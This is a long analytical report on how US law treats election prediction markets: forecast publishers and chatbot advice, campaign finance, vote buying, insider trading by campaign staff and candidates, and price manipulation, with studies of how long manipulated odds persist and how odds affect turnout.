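A company that runs a language model every morning and posts free win probabilities for every Senate race need not register, even if it earns money from advertising, because every reader sees the same numbers and the company doesn't manage anyone's account. Commissions for sending readers to Kalshi probably don't change that, since one of Taucher's books referred readers to four brokers. Adding "the market is at 55 cents, so buy" turns the forecast into trading advice, but the advice is still impersonal. Using software to produce the forecast shouldn't matter much either, because Urbina protected programs that calculated trading signals. The company would lose protection if it posted numbers it knew were false in order to profit from the price move.

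A second company charges $50 a month and sends every subscriber the same alert: "Buy Yes on A below 58 cents." If the contract is a swap, the company is a trading advisor, and the publisher exclusion doesn't help because it sells only advice. It can still use the 2000 exemption, though the CFTC could pursue it for advertising profits on trades that nobody made. It would lose the exemption if it connected to subscribers' accounts and placed the orders, and a hotline for individual questions would make it resemble AVCO. Taking 20% of each subscriber's actual profits would also weaken its position, since Urbina stressed that the plaintiffs in his case gained nothing from their customers' trades.

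The chatbot is the hardest case. A user might say that she holds 300 Yes contracts bought at 50 cents, has $2,000 in savings and needs the money by January, and ask whether to sell at 62 cents. If the chatbot tells her to sell 200, that advice depends on her position and circumstances, so the exemption doesn't apply, and a private answer isn't general dissemination. The operator could argue that no human at the company knows her or exercises judgment for her, which was part of what White meant by a profession. But the system used her circumstances to advise her, and she gets the same service as she would from a human adviser.

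The operator of a general-purpose chatbot has a better defence under the second part of the definition, because a company selling an assistant that also writes emails and debugs code is arguably not in the business of advising on trades. An exchange could hardly make that argument if it put the same model in its app under a button marked "Should I sell?" The registration duty in *Taucher* applied to people who advised more than 15 others a year, so a hobbyist whose bot helps three friends probably would not have to register, while a public chatbot would quickly exceed that number.

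Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. An operator that wants to stay close to *Taucher* can have the chatbot give everyone the same probability without advising how much to buy or when to sell. If a user enters only the contract and its price, the reply resembles the output of Taucher's software, which depended on prices and never on the customer. Two users may still get slightly different answers because language models sample their words at random, but those differences aren't tailored to the user.

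## Campaign law and insiders who trade on elections

Anyone may publish an election probability, but people who trade on an election can also be subject to campaign law and the CFTC's anti-fraud rules. Campaign law limits spending to influence the result, and the anti-fraud rules limit trading on secret information about the election.

### Contributions, expenditures and payments for votes

The Federal Election Campaign Act defines a contribution as a gift, loan or deposit of money "or anything of value" that a person makes "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. It defines an expenditure in nearly the same words but adds purchases and payments. In the 2026 cycle an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, but could spend any amount independently of the campaign.

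The literal definition of an expenditure covers buying 100 Yes contracts to help candidate A, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) to protect political speech. When an individual acts alone, only spending on communications that expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat, such as "vote for A", is an expenditure. A campaign's own spending counts even if it doesn't meet that test, and spending that a supporter coordinates with a campaign is a contribution.

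Foreign nationals, other than permanent residents, may not make contributions or expenditures in any federal, state or local election. A federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), but interpreted it as allowing foreign nationals to spend money on political issues if they don't expressly advocate for or against a candidate.

Two federal vote-buying statutes don't depend on these definitions. The first makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to pay or offer to pay people to register or vote when a federal office is on the ballot, even if the payer doesn't care whom they vote for. The second covers payments to vote for or against a candidate, or not to vote.

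The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the civil side of campaign law, does not appear to have issued any opinion or guidance on whether a trade can be a contribution or an expenditure. No public complaint seems to have raised the question either. The FEC could not have issued an advisory opinion this autumn, because that takes four votes and the commission was down to two members in October, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Anyone deciding how campaign law applies to a trade has to rely on the statutes and court decisions.

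### A supporter who buys to help a candidate

Suppose a supporter spends $50,000 on Yes contracts for candidate A in a quiet House race and raises the price from 40 cents to 60. CNN might report the jump, since it has a partnership with Kalshi and its commentators often cite the company's prices (Fortune, 2026).

If she acts alone, she has probably made no expenditure, because her order doesn't call on anyone to vote for A. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) argue that a trade is protected speech, expressing the trader's view of how the election will turn out. Even if they are right, predicting that A will win is different from asking people to elect her. The trade might still be illegal manipulation (see "Manipulating election odds, and the effect of odds on voters").

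If A's campaign manager asked her to buy, the trade looks much more like a contribution. FEC rules cover coordinated spending on things other than communications, and the agency has read "anything of value" broadly. In the dispute behind *RFR v. FEC* (2023), a group wanted to give Governor Ron DeSantis a petition with its signers' email addresses or phone numbers. The FEC unanimously treated the contact list as an in-kind contribution. A higher market price is less tangible than a list because nobody hands it to the campaign, but the campaign asked for it and can use it to raise money.

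The size of the contribution is also unclear. If she paid an average of 50 cents each for 100,000 contracts worth 40 cents, she spent $50,000 but could expect to lose only $10,000. When a company gives a campaign a discount, FEC rules count only the discount as a contribution, which suggests that the contribution here would be $10,000, though either amount is well over the limit.

### A campaign that trades with donors' money

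A campaign that buys contracts with donors' money has to report the payment, whatever its motive. FEC rules let campaigns invest spare funds if they return the money to the campaign account before spending it, so the trade may be lawful under campaign law. But the candidate can't keep the winnings, because federal law forbids the personal use of campaign funds. A campaign could also buy No contracts on its own candidate to hedge against the debts it would face after a loss, though donors might object.

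A trade could also disguise a contribution. Suppose a donor who has already given $3,500 arranges with the campaign to offer 20,000 Yes contracts at 5 cents each in a thin market where the fair price is 40 cents. The campaign buys them for $1,000 and sells them over the following week for $8,000, so the donor has in effect given it $7,000. The scheme works only if no other trader takes the offer first. The $7,000 is a contribution under any reading of the Act, and commodities law separately bans prearranged trades of this kind.

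### A foreign trader

A foreign trader who spends $50,000 to make A look strong benefits from the same narrow reading of "expenditure" as the American supporter. The FEC's regulation also bars foreign "disbursements" in connection with an election, and that broader word could cover a purchase of contracts. But it could cover a Londoner who buys on Polymarket purely for profit, too. A court would probably require proof that the trader meant to influence the vote, and after *Bluman* it might also require express advocacy.

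If A's campaign asked for the trade, it would probably be an illegal foreign contribution whatever its size, because foreigners cannot use the $3,500 allowance. Without coordination, campaign law probably would not cover the trade, and a foreign government could take advantage of that. If the trader concealed who was behind the money, prosecutors could use other statutes, such as the one on conspiracy to defraud the United States.

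### A bettor who shares winnings with voters

Suppose a trader with 10,000 Yes contracts on a Senate candidate promises that, if she wins, he will pay $20 to everyone who shows him an "I voted" sticker. He has offered to pay people for voting, which is a federal crime. He is not protected by paying only if she wins, because the offer alone is enough, and the Justice Department's manual for election prosecutors counts even a lottery chance as payment. An exchange that gave $10 in free contracts to anyone who had voted would have the same legal problem.

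Joshua Mitts, a law professor at Columbia, suggested that a local candidate might encourage supporters to buy contracts on her with their own money so that they have a stake in the result, according to Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*. Nobody pays these voters, so the vote-buying laws probably don't apply. Their incentive to vote is also small. A voter with 100 contracts receives $100 if the candidate wins, but if one vote has a 1-in-200 chance of deciding the race, voting adds only 50 cents to the voter's expected payout. Mitts called the idea somewhat abstract for this reason.

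Kalshi argues that betting on a race might make people more likely to vote in it, and presents this as a benefit. It accuses Wisconsin, which bars people from voting in races they have bet on, of "voter suppression", according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi attacks Wisconsin law banning election bets as 'voter suppression'* (2026). Several other states allow challenges to an election because voters or voting officials had bets on it. Bloomberg Law's *Midterms May Hinge on Prediction Market Preemption* (2026) describes those laws as untested, and suggests they might survive even if the exchanges defeat the states' sports-betting laws. A losing candidate could then try to challenge the result by citing trades made by the winner's supporters.

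### What counts as inside information

Inside information about an election means material, nonpublic facts that would help a trader predict the outcome. A private poll that matches the published ones is hardly material, but one that shows a candidate eight points ahead in a race the market prices as even could be worth a lot of money. Early vote counts are usually worth more than polls, and a candidate's unannounced decision to withdraw is worth the most, because withdrawing takes the price of her contract almost to zero. Better Markets' *Prediction Markets Fact Sheet* (2026) adds endorsements, large contributions and staff resignations.

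Even the best-informed campaign manager can only estimate who will win before the votes are in, but somebody often already knows the outcome of smaller contracts on a campaign. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN's examples of such contracts, which covered what Vice President JD Vance would say at a rally in Ohio, whether the Texas Senate candidates would debate by Thursday, and whom Barack Obama would endorse next. Speechwriters and schedulers could trade on these with near certainty.

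Information can be hard to get and still be public. Some polling places post their results on the door after closing. A trader who sends 50 people to photograph those results and a trader who builds a better model from published polls are both only doing research.

### Rule 180.1 and federal information

The CFTC's main weapon against insiders is Rule 180.1, which it adopted in 2011 and modelled on the SEC's anti-fraud rule for securities. Trading on a secret doesn't break the rule by itself. Farmers hedge with private knowledge of their own harvests, and the rule states that it does not require traders to disclose what they know. A trader who uses somebody else's secret breaks it if:

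1. the information is material and not public;
2. she owes a duty of trust or confidence to its source, such as her employer;
3. she trades on the information in breach of that duty;
4. she does so intentionally or recklessly.

Jeff Le Riche, who spent 20 years as a CFTC trial lawyer, told NPR (2026) that an investigation into a campaign staffer would focus on the employment agreement and the exchange's user agreement. The CFTC's case would be harder if the campaign had never told its staff to keep polls confidential. Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, told NPR that the agency has no record of bringing such cases and that courts have not clearly settled whether insider trading law applies to them.

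A separate provision of the Commodity Exchange Act bars federal employees, including members of Congress and their staff, from trading on nonpublic information they get through their jobs. The CFTC asked for comments on this bar in March, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *Will the CFTC's recent publications on prediction markets improve regulatory clarity?* (2026). The bar does not cover the state and county officials who run American elections.

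| Trader | What she does | Rule 180.1 | Bar on federal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign pollster | Buys before her client's poll comes out | Probably broken, if she owes the client confidentiality | Does not apply |
| Candidate | Buys No on herself, then withdraws | Doubtful, unless she misled the public | Does not apply |
| County election clerk | Buys after seeing unreleased vote counts | Probably broken | Does not apply, since she works for a county |
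| Federal prosecutor | Buys No on a candidate before an indictment becomes public | Probably broken | Broken |
| Train passenger | Overhears an aide discussing a withdrawal and trades on it | Probably not broken | Does not apply |

Rule 180.1 fits candidates badly because their plans are their own secrets. The investor Bill Ackman once suggested that Eric Adams, then running for mayor of New York, could place a large Polymarket bet on his rival Andrew Cuomo and then announce his withdrawal. White wrote in *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there* that this "feels profoundly illegal". Under the rule, much would depend on what such a candidate told voters after placing the bet. The CFTC could treat continued promises to stay in the race as fraud, but it would have a weaker case if he kept quiet.

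Exchange rules cover more than Rule 180.1 does. On February 25, 2026, the CFTC's enforcement division warned traders that they may violate exchange rules or federal law by trading on an event they can directly or indirectly influence, or by trading on confidential information in breach of a duty, according to Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026). The advisory created no new law, and the division also used it to remind exchanges of their own duty to monitor trading, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*.

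### Candidates who bet on themselves

The advisory described two traders whom Kalshi had already punished, a YouTube editor and a candidate for governor of California. In May 2025, videos on social media appeared to show the candidate trading on his own race. Kalshi contacted him the same day, and he admitted knowing that the trades were improper, according to Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). He had to give up $246.36, pay a $2,000 penalty and stay off the exchange for five years.

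In April 2026 Kalshi announced penalties against three congressional candidates. Matt Klein, a Minnesota state senator running for the US House, had bet $50 that he would win his primary. He chairs the committee that oversees sports betting and co-wrote legislation to restrict prediction markets. Klein apologised and said he had been curious about how the site worked, according to Axios' *Kalshi suspends Democratic U.S. House candidate for bet on own primary race* (2026). He accepted a $539.85 fine and a five-year suspension. Ezekiel Enriquez, a House candidate in Texas who had bet less than $100, paid $784.20 and received the same suspension, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Suspensions Include State Senator Sponsoring a Prediction Markets Ban*.

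Mark Moran, a Senate candidate in Virginia, refused to settle with Kalshi. He said he had bet $100 on himself expecting to get caught, to draw attention to the harm he thinks Kalshi does to young men. He also said the settlement would have violated his freedom of speech by forcing him to make a statement. Kalshi fined him more harshly because he "did not accept responsibility", according to the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi cracks down on candidates abusing platform as Pritzker targets insider trading*.

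On August 31, Kalshi announced that it had also fined Laurie Buckhout, a House candidate in North Carolina; Ben Midgley, who had run for governor of Maine; and Stephen Cloobeck, a billionaire who had bet $10,000 on his abandoned campaign for governor of California. It suspended each of them for three years, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. Klein, who had bet only $50, got a longer suspension of five years.

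These candidates broke exchange rules, but most of their bets did little harm. A candidate who bets on her own victory has one more reason to try to win. A bet that pays a candidate for losing or dropping out is more dangerous. The nearest American case is that of former congressman George Santos, who bet on Kalshi that he would not attend the State of the Union address, then posted a video promising to attend. He made more than $17,000. The CFTC made him return the profit and pay a $17,500 fine, and Kalshi fined him another $71,356 and banned him for life.

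The CFTC also settled with Gabriel Perez, President Trump's former teleprompter operator, who had used advance notice of speeches to bet on which words Trump would say. Perez gave back more than $100,000 and paid a $65,000 fine. In September regulators were investigating former congressman Adam Kinzinger over a Kalshi trade about the pardon he received from President Biden, according to *Federal regulator probing Trump critic Adam Kinzinger for betting on his own* (Cohen, 2026).

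Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone over a trade on a 2026 midterm race. In April, the CFTC filed its first insider-trading complaint over event contracts, against a soldier accused of using classified intelligence to bet on Polymarket, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *CFTC and Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets*. He also faces a federal indictment.

### Campaign staff

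Campaign staff have better information than the candidates' small bets suggest. One staffer on a statewide campaign in the South told NPR that colleagues bought contracts on their own candidate before an outside poll came out and sold them when the price jumped. The staffer had made "thousands" this way, and NPR checked the bet against market data. A second staffer, from the East Coast, described colleagues who set out to make a quick $5,000 by trading on private polls when the markets were new.

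Kalshi responded in May by checking its customers' names against the staff payments that federal campaigns report to the FEC. It blocks anyone who matches from trading on that campaign's race, whether or not the person has inside information. By July it had stopped "dozens" of attempts, according to NPR's *Campaign staffers keep trying to bet on races* (2026), but at least one staffer listed in the FEC records still managed to trade.

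Two former FEC commissioners pointed out that volunteers, lawyers, pollsters and subcontractors often don't appear in these records. Neither do friends a staffer might tip off or people who work on state and city campaigns. Small local races are also where a private poll is likely to be the only good one. Kalshi can't see trades on rival platforms, and the staffers in NPR's first report had used PredictIt and Polymarket.

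The Senate has voted unanimously to bar senators and their staff from these markets, but the rule doesn't cover campaign staff. Some campaigns have acted on their own. Representative Seth Moulton of Massachusetts banned trading in his House office and his campaign, and put the ban in the campaign's employee handbook. A written ban also gives the CFTC clearer evidence of a duty if a staffer ignores it. (The section "Proposals for changing the oversight" covers the bills in Congress.)

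### The British election date bets

British prime ministers choose when to call a general election, so insiders who learn the date early can profit by betting on it. On May 19, 2024, three days before Rishi Sunak announced a July election, his parliamentary aide Craig Williams bet £100 on July at odds of 5 to 1. In April 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people, including Williams, with cheating.

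Cheating is an offence under the Gambling Act 2005, so prosecutors don't have to show that a bet on an election date is a swap. But the Act doesn't say whether betting with confidential information counts as cheating. The trials, which are not due before 2027, should help settle that.

That year, Labour suspended Kevin Craig, one of its parliamentary candidates, after he bet that the Conservatives would win the seat he was contesting. He said he had meant to give any winnings to charity.

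### Election workers

Pennsylvania already requires election workers to swear that they won't bet on the election. Jim Allen, the elections director in Delaware County, outside Philadelphia, asked the county board to add prediction-market trading to the oath. Jared DeMarinis, who runs Maryland's elections, planned to ask his state board for a similar requirement. Both were still proposals when Tupikova (2026) reported on them on September 20 in *US Election Officials Move to Bar Poll Workers From Trading*.

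The new wording would matter most if courts decide that election contracts are swaps rather than bets, because a worker could then argue that the old oath doesn't cover them. It would also strengthen a case under Rule 180.1, because a worker who has sworn not to trade would have trouble denying that she owed the county a duty. Preemption probably wouldn't block the requirement, for the same reason that Delaware may be able to deny bettors the vote.

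Charles Stewart, who runs MIT's Election Data and Science Lab, told Michigan Public that most states have checks that would stop officials from changing results for profit. He worries more that the possibility will give people another reason to doubt a result, though he added that they don't need prediction markets for that. An oath does little about either problem unless someone checks the list of election workers against the exchanges' customer records, as Kalshi does for campaigns.

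### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Some economists defend insider trading because it moves prices toward the truth. Henry Manne made the classic argument about shares in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). Applied to elections, the argument is that if A's private polls show her losing and her staff sell, the price falls from 62 cents toward 45, and readers get a better forecast than public polls could give. The argument is strongest for polls that a campaign would never publish.

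The Southern campaign staffer in NPR's report offers weak support for Manne's argument that insider trading makes prices more accurate. The staffer doubted an outside poll that disagreed with the campaign's own numbers, but bought anyway because other traders would react to it. That trade moved the price toward a figure that the staffer, who had inside information, thought was wrong. Later the staffer saw internal polling that made a win look likely and bet again, which is closer to what Manne had in mind.

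Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose A's true chance is 62% on public information, and one trader in ten already knows the result, as could happen late on election night. The others buy and sell at random. A market maker can't tell them apart, so each order to buy suggests that A will win. To break even, she has to charge about 67 cents for a Yes contract and pay only about 57 cents to buy one. That 10-cent gap discourages ordinary traders from correcting the price, just as fees do. In a market this thin, driving away uninformed traders may reduce accuracy more than the insiders' trades improve it.

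The defence is weaker still when insiders can control the event or its timing. Santos's bet paid off because he misled other traders, and a candidate who planned to withdraw could delay the announcement until she had bought as many No contracts as she wanted. The price would eventually be accurate, but voters would learn the truth later than they otherwise might.

An accurate market price may itself cause harm if it reveals early vote counts. Officials generally keep results secret until the polls close so that a partial count doesn't affect whether people vote. If a clerk who has seen the mail ballots buys 5,000 contracts at noon, anyone watching the price can learn roughly what she knows.

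## Manipulating election odds, and the effect of odds on voters

Manipulators deliberately make an election market's price less accurate, whereas insider trading can make it more accurate. Commodities law treats manipulation as an offence against other traders, but the public worries mostly about its effect on voters, who don't trade but see the odds on television.

### The four elements of manipulation

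The Commodity Exchange Act bans manipulation without defining it. The usual test comes from CFTC decisions, chiefly *In re Cox* (1987), and requires the agency to prove four things:

1. The trader was able to influence the price.
2. The price was artificial, meaning that it didn't reflect legitimate supply and demand.
3. The trader caused the artificial price.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

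CFTC staff confirmed in March 2026 that the Commodity Exchange Act's bans on manipulative and deceptive devices apply to event contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026).

Suppose a supporter spends $50,000 on Yes contracts and raises candidate A's price from 40 cents to 60. The exchange's records of her orders and the price jump would establish ability and causation. Proving that the price was artificial is much harder. Regulators can compare a wheat futures price with what grain elevators are paying for wheat, but nobody can observe A's true chance of winning, and a win for A would not show that 60 cents was too high. The CFTC would need indirect evidence, such as the same contract selling for 41 cents on another exchange while she was paying 60. Evidence of intent would probably come from her messages, and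 one that said "Get her to 60 before the debate" would be enough.

Attempted manipulation is also illegal, and to prove it the CFTC needs to show only the intent and some act to carry it out. The intent must be to create an artificial price, and a trader can know that her order will move the market without having that intent. In *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), the trading firm DRW had bid for interest-rate futures, knowing that its bids would raise the price at which its own contracts settled. The judge ruled for DRW because it sincerely thought the futures were worth what it bid, and the CFTC hadn't shown that the price was artificial. A supporter who honestly believes that A's chance is 60% has a similar defence, even if she is also pleased that CNN will notice.

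The CFTC can also use Rule 180.1, its anti-fraud rule. If a trader buys No contracts on A and then posts a fabricated poll, the agency can charge her with deceiving the market. It must prove that she acted at least recklessly, but not that she created an artificial price. Proving any state of mind is harder when software places the orders (see "Who is legally responsible for automated forecasts and trades").

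### The French trader

In October 2024 a handful of Polymarket accounts spent tens of millions of dollars on contracts that would pay out if Donald Trump won. The contracts' price rose to about 60 cents while most polling models had the race close to even, and many people suspected manipulation. Polymarket traced the accounts to one French national. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) puts his bet at $45 million and cites it as a case of a "whale", a trader with far more capital than the rest, temporarily pushing up a candidate's odds.

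The trader, who called himself Théo, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he only wanted to make money. He thought the polls were underestimating Trump, and he paid for private surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. He also said he had bought in small amounts and opened extra accounts because other traders backed away when they saw him buying.

Théo was plainly able to move the price, and he did. The evidence on intent points the other way, because somebody who wants the public to see a jump has no reason to disguise his orders, while somebody who wants cheap contracts has every reason to. Trump's odds rose on other platforms too, though by less. Théo's winnings, reportedly about $85 million, settle nothing about whether 60 cents was the right price, since an event with an even chance still happens half the time. Under the four-part test what matters is that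 he seems to have believed it. (The CFTC would also have had trouble reaching a Frenchman on a site that was closed to Americans.)

A trader on Intrade, an Irish exchange, may have tried to manipulate the odds in the 2012 presidential race. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi found from the exchange's trading records that this one account supplied about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney there in the last two weeks of the race, and lost nearly $4 million. Romney's price was higher on Intrade than on Betfair for much of that time, so the trader was overpaying. But it's possible, based on the records, that the trader was a rich and stubborn Romney supporter.

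### Which contracts an exchange may list

Elections now fall outside the Special Rule, so the main federal limit on election contracts is Core Principle 3 of the Act. It allows a registered exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Core Principle 4 also requires exchanges to prevent manipulation and price distortion by monitoring trading, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)*.

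Regulators wrote the guidance on Core Principle 3 with commodities in mind. The CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement* asks an exchange to describe the cash market behind its contract, and an election has no cash market. The agency's staff have since adapted the principle by asking who controls the event. According to the law firm Akin, their March advisory warned that a contract may carry a higher risk of manipulation if it settles on the action of one person or a small group. The June proposal asked whether "a narrow set of actors" could control the outcome.

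That approach catches people who fix the event, but it largely misses people who push the price, as a few examples show.

| Contract pays if... | Can a few people decide the event? | Can a few thousand dollars move the price? |
|---|---|---|
| A wins the presidency | No | Barely |
| A wins a quiet House race | No | Yes |
| A withdraws before October | Yes, A can | Usually |
| A says "tariff" in a debate | Yes, A can | Usually |
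| A wins a town clerk's race that 20 votes will decide | Yes, a briber and 11 voters can | Yes |

The last three contracts are doubtful under the staff's approach. PTG (2026), a trade association of trading firms, wants the CFTC to refuse contracts on what a named person will say, because the speaker alone decides who gets paid. The House contract passes easily, although it is the one whose price a supporter could push up for publicity. A regulator could plausibly read "readily susceptible" to include any thinly traded contract. But every contract starts with no trading, so under that reading the principle would stop exchanges from listing almost anything new.

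The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) takes the opposite view and wants the CFTC to prohibit election contracts altogether, arguing that candidates and officials can manipulate the events. Its evidence is about war, such as an account that made more than $553,000 on Polymarket by betting on the removal of Iran's supreme leader moments before an airstrike killed him. That looks like insider trading on an event that a few officials controlled. Both problems apply to a contract on a candidate's withdrawal, but not to one on a Senate race with two million voters.

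An ordinary election contract has one protection against manipulation that a wheat contract lacks. A wheat manipulator can profit because her contracts may settle at the price she distorts. An election contract settles on the vote count, so a trader who pushes candidate A's price to 60 cents overpays without changing what the contract pays. The protection disappears if an exchange lists a second contract on the odds, such as "Will A be the favourite at noon on Friday?" A trader with enough of those contracts could cover her losses on the first.

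### What it costs to move a price

Suppose the last trade in a House race was at 50 cents, and sellers are offering these contracts:

| Price | Contracts offered | Cost of buying them all |
|---|---|---|
| 52 cents | 2,000 | $1,040 |
| 54 cents | 3,000 | $1,620 |
| 57 cents | 5,000 | $2,850 |

A supporter who buys all 10,000 contracts pays $5,510, and a site that displays the last price then shows 57%. If she sells them back at 50 cents each, she gets $5,000, so the seven-point jump cost her $510.

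She could do it for less, because once she has bought everything at 52 and 54 cents, buying a single contract at 57 is enough to change the display. The purchases cost $2,660.57, and if she sells the 5,001 contracts back at 50 cents, she loses only about $160. A site that shows the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell is harder to manipulate. If the best offer to buy is still 50 cents, it would show 53.5%.

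Both figures assume enough buyers at 50 cents. If they want only 1,000 contracts at that price and the next-highest bid is 45 cents, selling all 10,000 brings in $4,550, and her loss rises to $960.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of contracts on offer. With ten times as many at each price, she would spend $55,100 to buy them all and lose $5,100. In a presidential market with a million contracts on offer at every cent from 51 to 56, she would spend $3.21 million before the price reached 57 cents, and would lose $210,000 if she then sold at 50 cents.

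Keeping the price at 57 cents is a separate expense. Traders who still think A has an even chance will be willing to sell to her at that price, and she loses an average of 7 cents on each contract. If they sell her 200,000 contracts in a week, she needs $114,000 in cash and should expect to lose $14,000 of it. That is a lot for one supporter, but not for a Senate campaign's wealthier backers.

PTG likewise says that in thin markets a modest order can "sweep a shallow book" and produce a misleading signal. Its members make money by supplying the orders that thin markets lack, so they have an interest in the remedy, but the arithmetic is still correct. Most congressional markets are much more like the House race above than the presidential one.

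### Experiments on how long a push lasts

In a classic test of whether election odds can be manipulated, Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed random bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential race. They also studied suspected attempts to manipulate the Wall Street betting markets of 1880 to 1944 and the exchange TradeSports in 2004. In all three settings the trades moved prices at first, but other traders soon undid most of the change.

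This was the standard view for years, but in the field experiment behind it, Rhode and Strumpf made only 15 bets on two linked markets. The historical cases are also weak evidence because nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulation attempt.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided both problems with a much larger experiment on Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 markets on politics, war, AI, sport and other subjects to three groups. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose five points, in another they bought No until it fell five points, and they left the third alone. Because the assignment was random, any lasting gap between the groups had to come from their trades.

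| Time after the trade | Gap between the Yes and No groups | Share of the push that traders had undone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10 points | None |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Correction was fastest in the first week and then slowed. Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a theoretical model. After a push upward, traders who think the price is too high sell, but each sale brings the price closer to where it was and leaves less profit for the next seller. Some traders also treat the new price as information and raise their own estimates. In the model, the price would never come back if every trader fully adopted the new price as their own estimate.

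Markets with more traders recovered better from manipulation. After a week, traders had reversed 33% of the manipulated price change in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. They had reversed 47% where Metaculus carried the same question and 23% where it didn't, although that difference could more easily be due to chance. Regular polls also give election traders a good outside source to check prices against, which may be one reason prices recovered so quickly in the presidential markets Rhode and Strumpf studied.

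The 60-day figure may not apply to Kalshi. Manifold used play money that users could turn into charitable donations, and Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move. Manifold also sets prices by formula, so a price stays where the last trade left it until someone else trades, whereas professional market makers on an exchange can change their offers within seconds.

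They answered part of this with a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by four points, spending $15.72 on average. The gap between the groups shrank faster this time, but it remained after six days. Manifold then closed those markets, which ended the experiment.

Rasooly and Rozzi think they understated the danger, since a real manipulator could trade repeatedly and vary the size of her orders. They also suspect that the effect of a manipulation would last longer on a big exchange, because other traders would need more money to undo it. The second suggestion seems to conflict with their own finding that busier markets corrected faster. Neither experiment tested a market with millions of dollars at stake.

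In a laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some participants extra for a higher final market price. Those participants bid more, but the others allowed for this when deciding whether to sell, and prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators. However, the other participants knew that somebody had a reason to manipulate the price, while a voter or reporter who sees 57% in a headline usually doesn't.

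### A simulated whale

Smart and colleagues simulated a market in which one trader holds a large share of the money, which would be too expensive to test in a field experiment. Their model has 100 ordinary traders, who receive slightly noisy estimates of the true odds, and one whale, who always values the contract 10 points too high. The whale needed about 40% of the market's capital to cause a meaningful error.

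Their mathematics gives a simple rule behind this. Each trader's order grows with her budget and with the gap between her valuation and the price. When buying and selling balance, the price is the average of everyone's valuations, weighted by money:

price = (1 − *s*) × true odds + *s* × whale's valuation

where *s* is the whale's share of the capital. If the true odds are 50% and a whale with 40% of the money insists on 60%, the price is 54 cents.

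The 40% threshold therefore depends on how wrong the whale is, and Smart and colleagues note that it would vary with their assumptions. A manipulator could trade as though A's chance were 90% without believing it, and would then need only 10% of the money to move the price to the same 54 cents. The rule also suggests why Théo's effect was noticeable but not enormous. If he had held 15% of the money and valued Trump 20 points above everyone else, he would have moved the price by three points.

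Smart and colleagues also let the ordinary traders copy the market price to varying degrees. Moderate copying had little effect on how quickly the price recovered after a distortion. When traders relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and began to swing back and forth.

Real markets could correct more slowly than the simulated one, because simulated traders get a fresh reading of the true odds every round, while real traders may wait a week for a decent poll. But real markets could also correct faster, because new money would enter a presidential market to exploit the error, and none enters the simulation. Well-informed traders in the simulation profited from the whale's presence, and similar profits would attract new money to a real market.

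These studies measure how long a push to the price lasts, but a manipulator may not need it to last. If a producer takes a screenshot for the evening news while the price is at 57 cents, the broadcast will show that price even if the market corrects it by midnight. An AI forecaster that reads market prices could also pick up the manipulated price (see "How AI forecasts and market prices influence each other").

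### Do odds change how people vote?

Readers can easily mistake a probability of winning for a share of the vote. Suppose a forecast of a candidate's vote share in a two-candidate race has a standard error of three points, so that the result lands within three points of the forecast about two times in three. A candidate expected to get 50.9% of the vote then has a 62% chance of winning. Moving her odds from 50% to 57% corresponds to adding about half a point to her expected vote, but a reader who takes 57% for a vote share will think she is leading by 14 points.

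In a survey experiment reported in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes described a Senate race to some people by its projected vote share and to others by the probability of winning. Those shown probabilities were more certain about who would win, and some confused the two measures. In a second experiment, participants played an election game in which they paid to vote and earned money if their side won. They voted less as the probability of winning moved away from 50%, while projected vote share had no such effect.

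The game is the weakest step in applying this research to real turnout. Its players had only a financial reason to vote, so it made sense to save the fee when the result looked settled. Real voters also vote out of habit or duty, and few expect their vote to decide a Senate race. Westwood and colleagues also cited decades of American surveys in which people who expected a lopsided result were a little less likely to say they had voted, but those people may differ in other ways, such as how closely they follow politics.

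Before the 2010 elections for governor, Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues showed some voters a poll that made the race look close and others a poll that made it look one-sided. The voters changed their estimates of how close the race was, but the two groups turned out at about the same rate. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect on turnout.

Evidence from France suggests otherwise. Until a reform in 2005, some French overseas territories voted after the mainland's exit polls had already made the result public. Rebecca Morton, Daniel Müller and colleagues compared turnout before and after the reform and estimated that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner, a pattern known as the bandwagon effect.

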